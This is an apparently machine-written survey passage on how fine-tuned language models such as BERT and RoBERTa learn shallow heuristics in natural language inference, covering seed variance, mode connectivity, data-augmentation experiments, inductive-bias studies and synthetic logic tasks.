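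They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model needs a spurious feature to get the best in-distribution score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, so a model that classifies photographs of lesions scores better if it uses the marks. Repeated training runs should then all produce models with the same fault. Under underspecification, a model without the fault could score just as well, and the fault varies between runs.

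BERT's results on swapped subjects and objects fit underspecification. Its results on passives are harder to classify. Every run failed on them, but structural failure is an unlikely explanation because a model that handled passives correctly would lose little accuracy on MNLI. The cause may be the pre-trained weights, which all 100 runs shared. That would fit Min and colleagues' finding that training on swapped subjects and objects hardly helped with passives.

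To test the effect of pre-training, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained the larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Picking the model with the best MNLI score would therefore help little, if at all, in finding one that does well on HANS.

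In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained the smaller BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each version five times. On HANS's non-entailed pairs, two models agreed on 88.3% of the labels if they started from the same pre-trained weights and on 81.9% if they didn't. On MNLI, the figures were 93.6% and 90.1%. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed.

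Each pre-training run took Sellam and colleagues about four and a half days on 16 of Google's machine-learning chips. Most researchers can't repeat pre-training, so they use weights that someone else has released. Even the 100-run study therefore covers only one set of pre-trained weights, and BERT models that start from other pre-trained weights might do better on passives.

Newer and larger models can also vary a lot between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. The differences in accuracy between these runs were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the study tried. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7, so three runs can show that accuracy is unstable but are too few to estimate precisely how much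 it varies.

In-distribution scores also sometimes vary between training runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on the small NLI dataset RTE, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

### The line between two models

If two runs have nearly the same MNLI score, their weights may be slightly different versions of one solution or belong to separate solutions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this with the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues. They mixed the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

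θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

When α is 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of the two models' values. Juneja and colleagues increased α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured each mixture's loss on 512 MNLI examples. The barrier between the models is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line between the two end values:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ_α) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B)]

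If both models have a loss of 0.45 and their average has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.15. If there is almost no barrier along the line between them, the models are linearly connected and belong to the same "basin" of low loss.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs with the five that did worst. The best models were well connected to each other, and so were the worst, but the MNLI loss tended to rise between a good model and a bad one. This measurement uses no HANS examples, yet it separates models by how they behave on HANS.

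They then grouped all 100 models by the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The barrier suggests that the 12 are not just at an earlier stage of the same solution, because training usually lowers the loss and so is unlikely to move a model straight across a region where the loss is higher. In a similar experiment on QQP, some models near the edge of the weaker group moved towards the better group late in training, but those near the weaker group's centre became more firmly part of it.

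Juneja and colleagues call the better models "generalising", but 30.1% is well below chance. They suggest that the larger group uses phrase-based heuristics, while the smaller one treats sentences as unordered sets of words. Their evidence is that the smaller group tends to do better on non-entailed constituent pairs. This explanation can't be quite right, because a model that only checked for shared words would accept all of those pairs too. The two groups may favour different heuristics, but the result doesn't separate models that infer from models that don't.

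There are other reasons for caution:

- The groups also differ on MNLI, where they average 84.4% and 83.9%. On QQP the better group is only slightly ahead on the PAWS challenge set, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 43.6 against 42.4.
- RoBERTa models showed no clear groups, and they did better on the overlap pairs than BERT.
- The basins are not isolated. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between good and bad models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant.

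A barrier doesn't prove that two models use different rules, either. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that two models use different mechanisms if they can't be linearly connected even after accounting for symmetries in the architecture. For instance, reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged but can create a barrier. Juneja and colleagues looked for such reorderings within BERT's attention heads and found none, which makes reordering a less likely explanation. However, *BUMP* (2026) notes that the first demonstration of linear connectivity for transformers, in 2025, required a broader class of symmetries than reorderings.

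### Does success on one test predict success on another?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that image classifiers' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were strongly correlated across many models and datasets. This need not conflict with the correlation of 0.07 for HANS, because Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models, while D'Amour and colleagues compared BERT models whose MNLI scores were within one point of each other. A generally better model may score higher on both kinds of test even if small differences between runs on one test don't predict differences on the other.

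Two challenge sets can therefore appear to measure the same ability just because better models do better on both. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried to remove this effect. They fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo 2 models (7 to 32 billion). Each run used 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They tested the models on the other dataset and on HANS, ANLI, PAWS, RTE, WNLI and SciTail, which is based on science exam questions. They left out neutral examples, so guessing would score 50%.

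Their method has three steps:

1. At several checkpoints in a run, measure accuracy on the in-distribution test set and on each of the others.
2. For each out-of-distribution set, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Correlate these differences between every two out-of-distribution sets.

Suppose a checkpoint's MNLI score predicts 55% on HANS and 60% on RTE, but the checkpoint gets 58% and 57%. It is three points better than expected on HANS and three points worse on RTE. If this happens at many checkpoints, the partial correlation between HANS and RTE is negative.

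Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the correlations between test sets. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no substantial difference.

The ordinary accuracies also show why one test set isn't enough. These are averages over three runs for the largest model of each family, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples:

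| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

SciTail alone would suggest that OPT generalises much better, and PAWS alone would suggest the opposite.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than this comparison. When a model stays near 50% on a test set, as OPT does on PAWS, most of the variation in its score between checkpoints may be noise, which can't correlate reliably with anything. The method also measures whether two scores rise and fall together during training, rather than whether models that do well on one test do well on the other.

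But D'Amour and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement among their 100 fully trained BERT models. One of their tests adds the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which changes the word overlap but not the correct label. The models' scores on this test had a rank correlation of only 0.2 with their scores on HANS, although both tests are supposed to measure reliance on word overlap.

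A HANS score is therefore poor evidence that a model can or cannot draw inferences in general. A very low score still shows that a particular model mishandles particular constructions. Researchers need to repeat the fine-tuning, and ideally the pre-training, before extending that claim to BERT as a whole. Claims about inference in general require several test sets that differ in more than their wording.

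Sellam and colleagues offer a statistical method for the first of these problems, which repeatedly takes random samples of both the pre-training seeds and the test examples and calculates how much the average score changes. On HANS, pairs from one template are so similar that sampling individual pairs would still overstate how certain the result is for new constructions. Sampling whole templates would be a better check.

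## Experiments that control what the training data show

Repeated training runs suggest that MNLI contains too little evidence to settle how a model treats swapped subjects and objects. Researchers can test this by changing the training data. Some remove counterexamples to a heuristic from a real dataset, or add more. Others build an artificial dataset in which a heuristic and a valid rule predict the same label for each training example, then test the model on examples where the predictions differ to see whether it learned the heuristic or the rule.

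### Removing counterexamples from MNLI

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained models and a randomly initialized BERT on MNLI and, separately, on QQP. They tested the MNLI models on HANS and the QQP models on the Quora part of PAWS. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
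| BERT, smaller | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. In earlier studies, BERT labeled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly. If these models did too, an overall score of 62.5% means about 25% accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, where the heuristics fail, and the best model's 77.1% means about 54%.

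Pre-training evidently helps with HANS, and it could do so in two ways. A model might learn from ordinary text that word order matters and apply this whatever the fine-tuning data contain. Or pre-training might make the model better at learning from the few MNLI examples that contradict the heuristic. To find out which, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They removed the highest-ranked pairs, fine-tuned the models on the remaining data, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random examples.

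Removing random examples made no difference. Removing the high-overlap pairs lowered every model's HANS score, and once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than the BERT without pre-training. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better. This supports the second explanation, that most of these models depended on a small part of the fine-tuning data to learn about word order in NLI.

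However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, while only a few hundred non-entailed pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. Most of the removed pairs must therefore have had at least one word in the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise. The models may have learned from these near-counterexamples too, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred pairs caused the whole gain.

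DeBERTa-large, a later model related to BERT, also depends on such examples. A dataset page on Hugging Face reports the model's accuracy after training on MNLI with and without "minority examples", which go against the dataset's usual patterns. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 57.5% on a test set of such examples, but only from 91.1% to 88.7% on the original test set.

### Why one count gives 261 counterexamples and another 727

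McCoy and colleagues found 261 pairs in MNLI's training data that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, while Tu and colleagues found 727. Both counts are supposed to cover non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and neither paper explains the difference.

The counts most likely differ because the two groups matched words differently. Anyone writing a matching program has to decide, for example, whether to ignore capital letters and punctuation, how to split "don't", and whether a word that occurs twice in the hypothesis must also occur twice in the premise. The breakdown of the two counts fits this explanation. Tu and colleagues place 85% of their pairs, about 618, in the lexical overlap category and the other 109 under the two narrower heuristics. McCoy and colleagues place 189 and 72. Most of the extra pairs are therefore ones whose words appear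 in a different order or with gaps, where the rule for matching words matters most. This explanation is a conjecture, but anyone could check it using the 261 pairs that McCoy and colleagues list on GitHub.

The choice of count makes little difference to the argument. The counterexamples are 0.07% of the training data by one count and 0.19% by the other.

### Longer fine-tuning

BERT's accuracy on MNLI stops rising after about three passes over the training data, so researchers usually stop there. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 passes and found that accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Their average was 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in the original HANS study. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since the 100 BERT models described in the previous section averaged 57%.

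Models take longer to learn the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found that training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes through the data to get near zero. Accuracy on similar pairs outside the training data levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for average accuracy. Because accuracy also rose on pairs the model had not trained on, the extra passes did more than help it memorise individual examples. Researchers who stop training when the MNLI score levels off will therefore tend to get a model that relies on overlap more than it would after further training.

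### Weak gains on PAWS

Pre-training helped much less with PAWS. The smaller BERT did worse than the same model without pre-training, and all five models scored far below the roughly 69% they would have got by always answering "not a paraphrase". Tu and colleagues suspected that QQP has too few pairs with the same words but different meanings for a model to learn such a difficult pattern.

They tested this by training on the challenge sets themselves, with 11,990 examples from each. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and have more complex grammar. They also come from real questions, whereas HANS sentences follow 30 templates that a model can learn to recognise. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore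 depends on the pattern, and how quickly it learns HANS is a poor guide to how many it will need for other patterns.

Training on several related datasets at once made the existing counterexamples more useful. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, its PAWS score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. The score fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 QQP pairs with the same words but different meanings, and only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Most of the gain therefore depended on less than 0.1% of QQP. It is still uncertain how much BERT had learned about meaning, because 45.9% is well below 69%, and a model can improve on PAWS just by answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

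The equivalent experiment on MNLI raised BERT's HANS score from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa. BERT's gain came almost entirely from the lexical overlap pairs, where its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. It gained less than three points on the constituent pairs and less than one on the subsequence pairs. Most of MNLI's counterexamples also belong to the lexical overlap category, so BERT improved mainly where the training data gave it evidence.

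### Adding pairs from the HANS templates

McCoy and colleagues made the opposite change. They added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, 1,000 from each of the 30 HANS templates, which increased the training data by about 8%. None of these pairs appear in the test set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA, the older model without access to word order, reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

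BERT's perfect score could mean that it had memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments. In each, they left six templates out of the training data and tested the model on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy on constructions for which they left out both the entailed and the non-entailed template in the same experiment.

| Construction left out | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs |
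|---|---|---|
| Phrase after the subject ("The judge behind the manager...") | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 84% | 100% |
| Adverb ("Probably..." or "Certainly...") | 84% | 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that..." or "remembered that...") | 98% | 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause next to an "unless" or "although" clause | 17% | 97% |

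In the first three rows, BERT usually gave the right answer for a construction missing from the added pairs. The row for "unless" and "because" has to be read across both columns. BERT correctly classified "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" as not entailing "The senators ran". But it also classified "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" as not entailing "The banker ran", an inference it had always classified correctly before the augmentation. It had become more likely to predict non-entailment for such clauses, whatever the first word meant.

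Passives are the clearest case of a new heuristic replacing an old one. In one experiment, all the passives in the added data were entailed, and BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives. In another, all were non-entailed, and BERT scored 0% on entailed ones. Each time, it had apparently learned which label went with passive premises and ignored who did what to whom.

BERT also improved on a construction that HANS doesn't contain. On the "more nasty than" comparisons by Dasgupta and others, accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, with no loss on entailed ones. Accuracy on long non-entailed pairs rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on long pairs because most HANS sentences are short. If so, what BERT learned depended partly on sentence length, which has nothing to do with entailment.

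### Adding swapped sentences from MNLI

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and took them from MNLI. They used each original hypothesis as a new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labeled neutral. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs without checking them by hand. Some sentences are odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some labels are doubtful. If a seller met a buyer, the buyer probably also met the seller, so that pair may not be neutral. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

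On HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, average accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with the smallest set, and to 71% and 73% with the two larger ones. On the subject-object swaps themselves, it rose from 19% to 53% with the smallest set and to 100% with the other two. Shuffling the words and assigning random labels produced no reliable improvement, so the model needed examples in which word order was informative.

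Accuracy on the other constructions indicates whether BERT learned anything general. The table shows this accuracy before augmentation and with the largest set. The last column averages the two kinds of pair, because a model can do better on one kind just by changing how readily it answers "entailment".

| Construction | Non-entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase after the subject | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
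| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |
| Adverb | 6% → 13% | 100% → 96% | 53% → 54.5% |

The augmentation did not target any of the first three constructions, but all three improved even after allowing for the losses on entailed pairs. Min and colleagues take these gains as support for their "missed connection" hypothesis, with passives as a possible exception. The method looks less effective when judged by the averages than by the non-entailed scores alone. On passives, BERT ended up worse than guessing, because it rejected a third of the valid inferences and only 13% of the invalid ones.

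Answering "non-entailment" whenever a noun has moved to the other side of the verb would also produce most of this pattern, and is a much simpler rule than grammar. A noun changes sides in every swapped sentence, in the non-entailed pairs with relative clauses and conjunctions, and when "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" is paired with "The doctors saw the manager". No noun changes sides in the non-entailed passives, where "The senators were helped by the managers" becomes "The senators helped the managers", or in the subsequence pairs, which copy part of the premise unchanged. Accuracy on the subsequence pairs rose only from 5% to 23%.

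The rule can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also went from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where no words change position. But the constructions that improved most share the movement found in the training examples, which weakens the transfer as evidence for abstract grammar.

Training on passives didn't fix the errors on passives either. Min and colleagues turned MNLI sentences into passives, keeping the meaning in some pairs and reversing it in others. After training with the largest set of these pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS passives was 1%. One possible reason is that their pairs had an active premise and a passive hypothesis, whereas HANS has the reverse.

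Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, left the training pairs unchanged but gave BERT a graph of the meaning of each MNLI and HANS sentence, marking, among other things, who did what to whom. BERT scored 52% on HANS without the graphs, 47% when they were written out as text and 49% when a separate network encoded them. Given only the graphs, it scored 74% on MNLI and 51% on HANS, and it answered "entailment" for 98.3% of the HANS pairs. The result fits the view that training on MNLI does little to make a model use such information, even when it is available. It is not conclusive, because the graphs were generated by a program and may contain mistakes, and BERT hadn't seen the notation in pre-training. The paper also reports 82% on HANS for GPT-4o, which was prompted rather than fine-tuned on NLI.

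### Training data that fit two rules

In a real dataset, nobody knows exactly which rules fit the examples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, avoided this problem with artificial sentences. Their dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), contains 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. Each task combines one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features:

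- Linguistic: whether the main verb ends in "-ing", whether there is an irregular past-tense verb, whether there is an adjective, and whether the sentence has a particular construction that separates "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep".
- Surface: whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case.

During training, the two features always occur together. In one task, for example, the training data include these sentences:

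- Class 1: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase."
- Class 0: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

The first has a main verb in "-ing" and the word "the", and the second has neither. (It does contain "destroying", but that isn't the main verb.) A model can therefore learn either rule without making a mistake. The test sentences separate the rules:

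- "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children."
- "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children."

The linguistic rule assigns the first sentence to class 1 and the second to class 0, while the surface rule does the reverse. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

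Warstadt and colleagues summarise the answers with a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model puts in class 1 and class 0 correctly, according to the linguistic rule, and FP and FN are the numbers it puts in each class wrongly. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. If there are 50 test sentences of each class and the model follows the linguistic rule on 40 of each, the score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500, or 0.6.

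### Representing a feature and preferring it

To see how pre-training affects this preference, Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version of the smaller RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature on its own, using training data that fit only one rule. Most models did this almost perfectly, even on new templates. But models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and the "eager to" construction. The main comparison excludes such failures, because a model can't rely on a feature it doesn't represent.

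When the training data fitted both rules, the 12 new models mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa chose the linguistic rule fairly often, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. A model thus needs far less text to represent these features than to prefer them. Min and colleagues made the same distinction in their "missed connection" hypothesis, but here the researchers knew exactly which rules the training data allowed.

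Next they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples (10, 30 or 100 in a training set of 10,000 sentences), which are sentences on which the rules disagree, labelled by the linguistic rule. The models pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those with 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models with 1 million words never fully switched. With more pre-training, a model therefore needs fewer counterexamples, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' results on real data.

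The competing feature also matters. Few models relied much on sentence length, even without counterexamples, whereas reliance on title case was hard to overcome. When title case competed with irregular verbs, the public RoBERTa needed 0.1% counterexamples, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%. The public RoBERTa usually did not rely on the presence of "the", although that alone would have classified every training sentence correctly.

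The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of data quantity, because only the public model was trained on some kinds of text, such as news. A larger limitation is that the results may not fully apply to NLI. The linguistic features in MSGS are simple properties of one sentence, while entailment depends on a combination of grammar, word meaning and background knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues expect that models would need more data to prefer such a complex feature, and they point out that RoBERTa makes heuristic errors in NLI despite its linguistic bias in their tests.

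### Extractability and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that two quantities predict which feature a model will use. The first is how easily the model can extract each feature after pre-training. The second is the evidence against the spurious feature, measured as the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature, which determines the label.

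They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL). A classifier trains on a small block of examples and predicts the labels of the next block, then trains on both and predicts the one after that, and so on. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and the MDL is the total cost:

MDL = Σ −log₂ p(correct label of example i | earlier blocks)

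A label takes 1 bit to encode if the classifier is guessing between two classes, but only about 0.015 bits if it gives the correct class 99% probability. A feature that the model learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. The ratio MDL(spurious) / MDL(target) is high when the target feature is easy to extract relative to the spurious one.

Lovering and colleagues first used sequences of ten numbers and a small network without pre-training. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, with an MDL of about 400 bits. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers match, with an MDL of nearly 400,000 bits, the network still made errors even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

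The second experiment used grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, in 20 datasets with different pairs of features. In one dataset, the target feature was whether a word such as "ever" appears in a suitable negative context, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contains a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical and has only the spurious feature, so it is a counterexample.

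For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a model solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, T5 learned the correct rule even from data without counterexamples.

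Part of this correlation follows from how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. For the English sentences, they computed the target feature's MDL by training the model to distinguish sentences with both features from those with only the spurious one. A model has to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples, so it isn't surprising that a distinction learned quickly in one setting needs few examples in the other. But in most cases the ratio predicted the outcome better than the MDL of either feature alone, so the competition between features does seem to matter. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause.

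Their account fits what happens with MNLI. They cite earlier work that used BERT's representations to identify who did what in a sentence, with over 90% accuracy. BERT therefore encodes this information, but shared words are probably easier to detect, and well under 1% of the training pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. In the number experiment, such a small share of counterexamples was enough only when the target feature was as easy to extract as the spurious one.

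### The same biases under reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can use reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples. The model produces text and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the two quantities in this setting. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned a reward for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the review, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

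When trained without counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, the model also needed more counterexamples before it stopped relying on the spurious feature. It needed 1% counterexamples in one task, 5% in the task with ratings, and 50% in a task where the target feature depended on counting spaces. In that task, GPT-2 also began to fail on prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative text every time.

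Cruz and colleagues tested one target feature and one spurious feature at a time, and they left out training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. Their results show that the bias isn't limited to training on labelled examples, at least for GPT-2, but the study didn't test whether today's much larger models share it.

### Rejecting a heuristic without learning the rule

A model can stop relying on a heuristic without learning the valid rule. Suppose it learns to answer "yes" when the target and spurious features are both present and "no" when the spurious feature appears alone. It will then get every counterexample right, but the training data don't determine its answer when the target feature appears alone.

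Lovering and colleagues tested this case with their number sequences, and Cruz and colleagues tested it with GPT-2. When the target features were hard, Lovering and colleagues' network handled sequences with both features but did not learn to classify those with only the target. For GPT-2, more counterexamples improved behaviour on prompts with only the target in the task with ratings, but generally not in the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that in those tasks GPT-2 may have learned a separate response for each kind of training prompt.

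The corresponding case in NLI is an entailed pair whose sentences share few words. HANS has no such pairs, so a model could score 100% on it by adding exceptions to the overlap heuristic. BERT's failures on passives after augmentation suggest that it learned some exceptions of this kind.

Exceptions for particular templates can't explain all the transfer. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, BERT distinguished "probably" from "certainly" without any added pairs for either, and it handled relative clauses correctly with both of their templates left out. So pre-training does more than help a model memorise rare examples. This is the best support these experiments give to the inference reading, but it is limited to certain constructions. BERT did not correctly identify who helped whom in a passive sentence, as it would have if it had learned the general rule from "The lawyer saw the actor"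 and "The actor saw the lawyer".

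## Logic problems where the correct procedure is known

Unlike NLI, simple logic problems have a known procedure that finds the answer in every case, so researchers can compare a model's behavior with that procedure. A program can generate as many problems as researchers want and label them without error. If a model still learns heuristics from these problems, artifacts from human annotators can't be the reason.

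### Learning to apply stated rules

Clark and colleagues gave RoBERTa lists of facts and rules, each followed by a statement to classify as true or false. One list contains the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The statement "Bob is green" is true, and its proof applies two rules in a row. Any statement that doesn't follow from the list counts as false. No list appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model couldn't memorise particular rules.

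The table shows accuracy on statements that need three to five rules in a row, depending on the longest chain in the training data.

| Longest chain in training | Three rules | Four rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated facts only) | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Two rules | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| Three rules | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Five rules | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The model trained on chains of up to three rules did almost as well on chains of five. The model in the first row scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to label every statement false unless it appeared in the list, a heuristic that fitted all its training data.

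Clark and colleagues also removed single sentences from the lists. When the sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When the proof depended on the sentence, the answer should have changed from true to false, but the model still answered "true" 19% of the time. Its 99% accuracy on ordinary test problems therefore overstates how closely its answers depended on the proofs.

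Results on problems from other sources were mixed. The model trained on the longest chains solved nearly all of a well-known puzzle about which birds can fly. On the most complex of four hand-written rule sets about electrical circuits, it scored 76.7%, while a model trained on chains of at most one rule scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors made by the models trained on longer chains involved the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not met, and that conclusion took a form that was very rare in the training data. Accuracy was 66.6% on facts and rules paraphrased by crowd workers, but rose to 98.8% after training on other paraphrases.

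Talmor and colleagues left out part of the necessary information, as in the example of the whale's belly button. RoBERTa scored 99.7% when the input contained everything it needed, and 88.8% when it had to supply a fact such as "a whale is a mammal" itself. To explain the errors, they tested the model on the missing facts separately. It scored 99.7% on problems where it got all these facts right and 13.0% where it got them all wrong. Giving the model the facts it got wrong raised its overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.

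The 13.0% is good evidence for inference. If a model classifies "a whale is a fish" as true and the input states that fish have no belly button, valid inference leads to the wrong answer that whales have none.

Talmor and colleagues had to design their data carefully to get these results. In one task, the model had to detect, for example, that a list already named all four members of a band. When the training data contained no irrelevant facts, the model simply counted sentences regardless of their content.

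### SimpleLogic

Most of these tests used the same generator as the training data. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues examined what happens when the generator changes but the kind of problem doesn't. They defined a set of problems called SimpleLogic, which consist of facts about Alice, if-then rules and a query:

- A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Their ordinary meanings don't matter.
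- Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and there are at most four times as many rules as adjectives.
- Finding the answer takes at most six steps of reasoning.

A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions are all among the facts, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Suppose the facts are that Alice is kind and tall, and the rules are "If kind, then calm", "If calm and tall, then proud" and "If proud and shy, then angry".

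1. Alice is kind, so the first rule adds "calm".
2. She is now known to be calm and tall, so the second rule adds "proud".
3. The third rule requires "shy", which is not a fact and is not the conclusion of any rule, so the procedure stops.

The query "Alice is proud" is true and takes two steps, while "Alice is angry" is false.

The weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand make BERT carry out forward chaining layer by layer. Their theorem covers every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps, where n is the number of layers. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps. The weights work as follows:

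1. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a number that shows whether it is known to be true. Dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty slots, and a fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.
2. In each later layer, the attention mechanism, which lets one position in the input read from others, finds conclusions that match each condition and copies their truth values.
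3. The layer then checks whether all three conditions of a rule hold. If s is the sum of their truth values, the conclusion gets the value 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].
4. The last layer reads off the value for the query.

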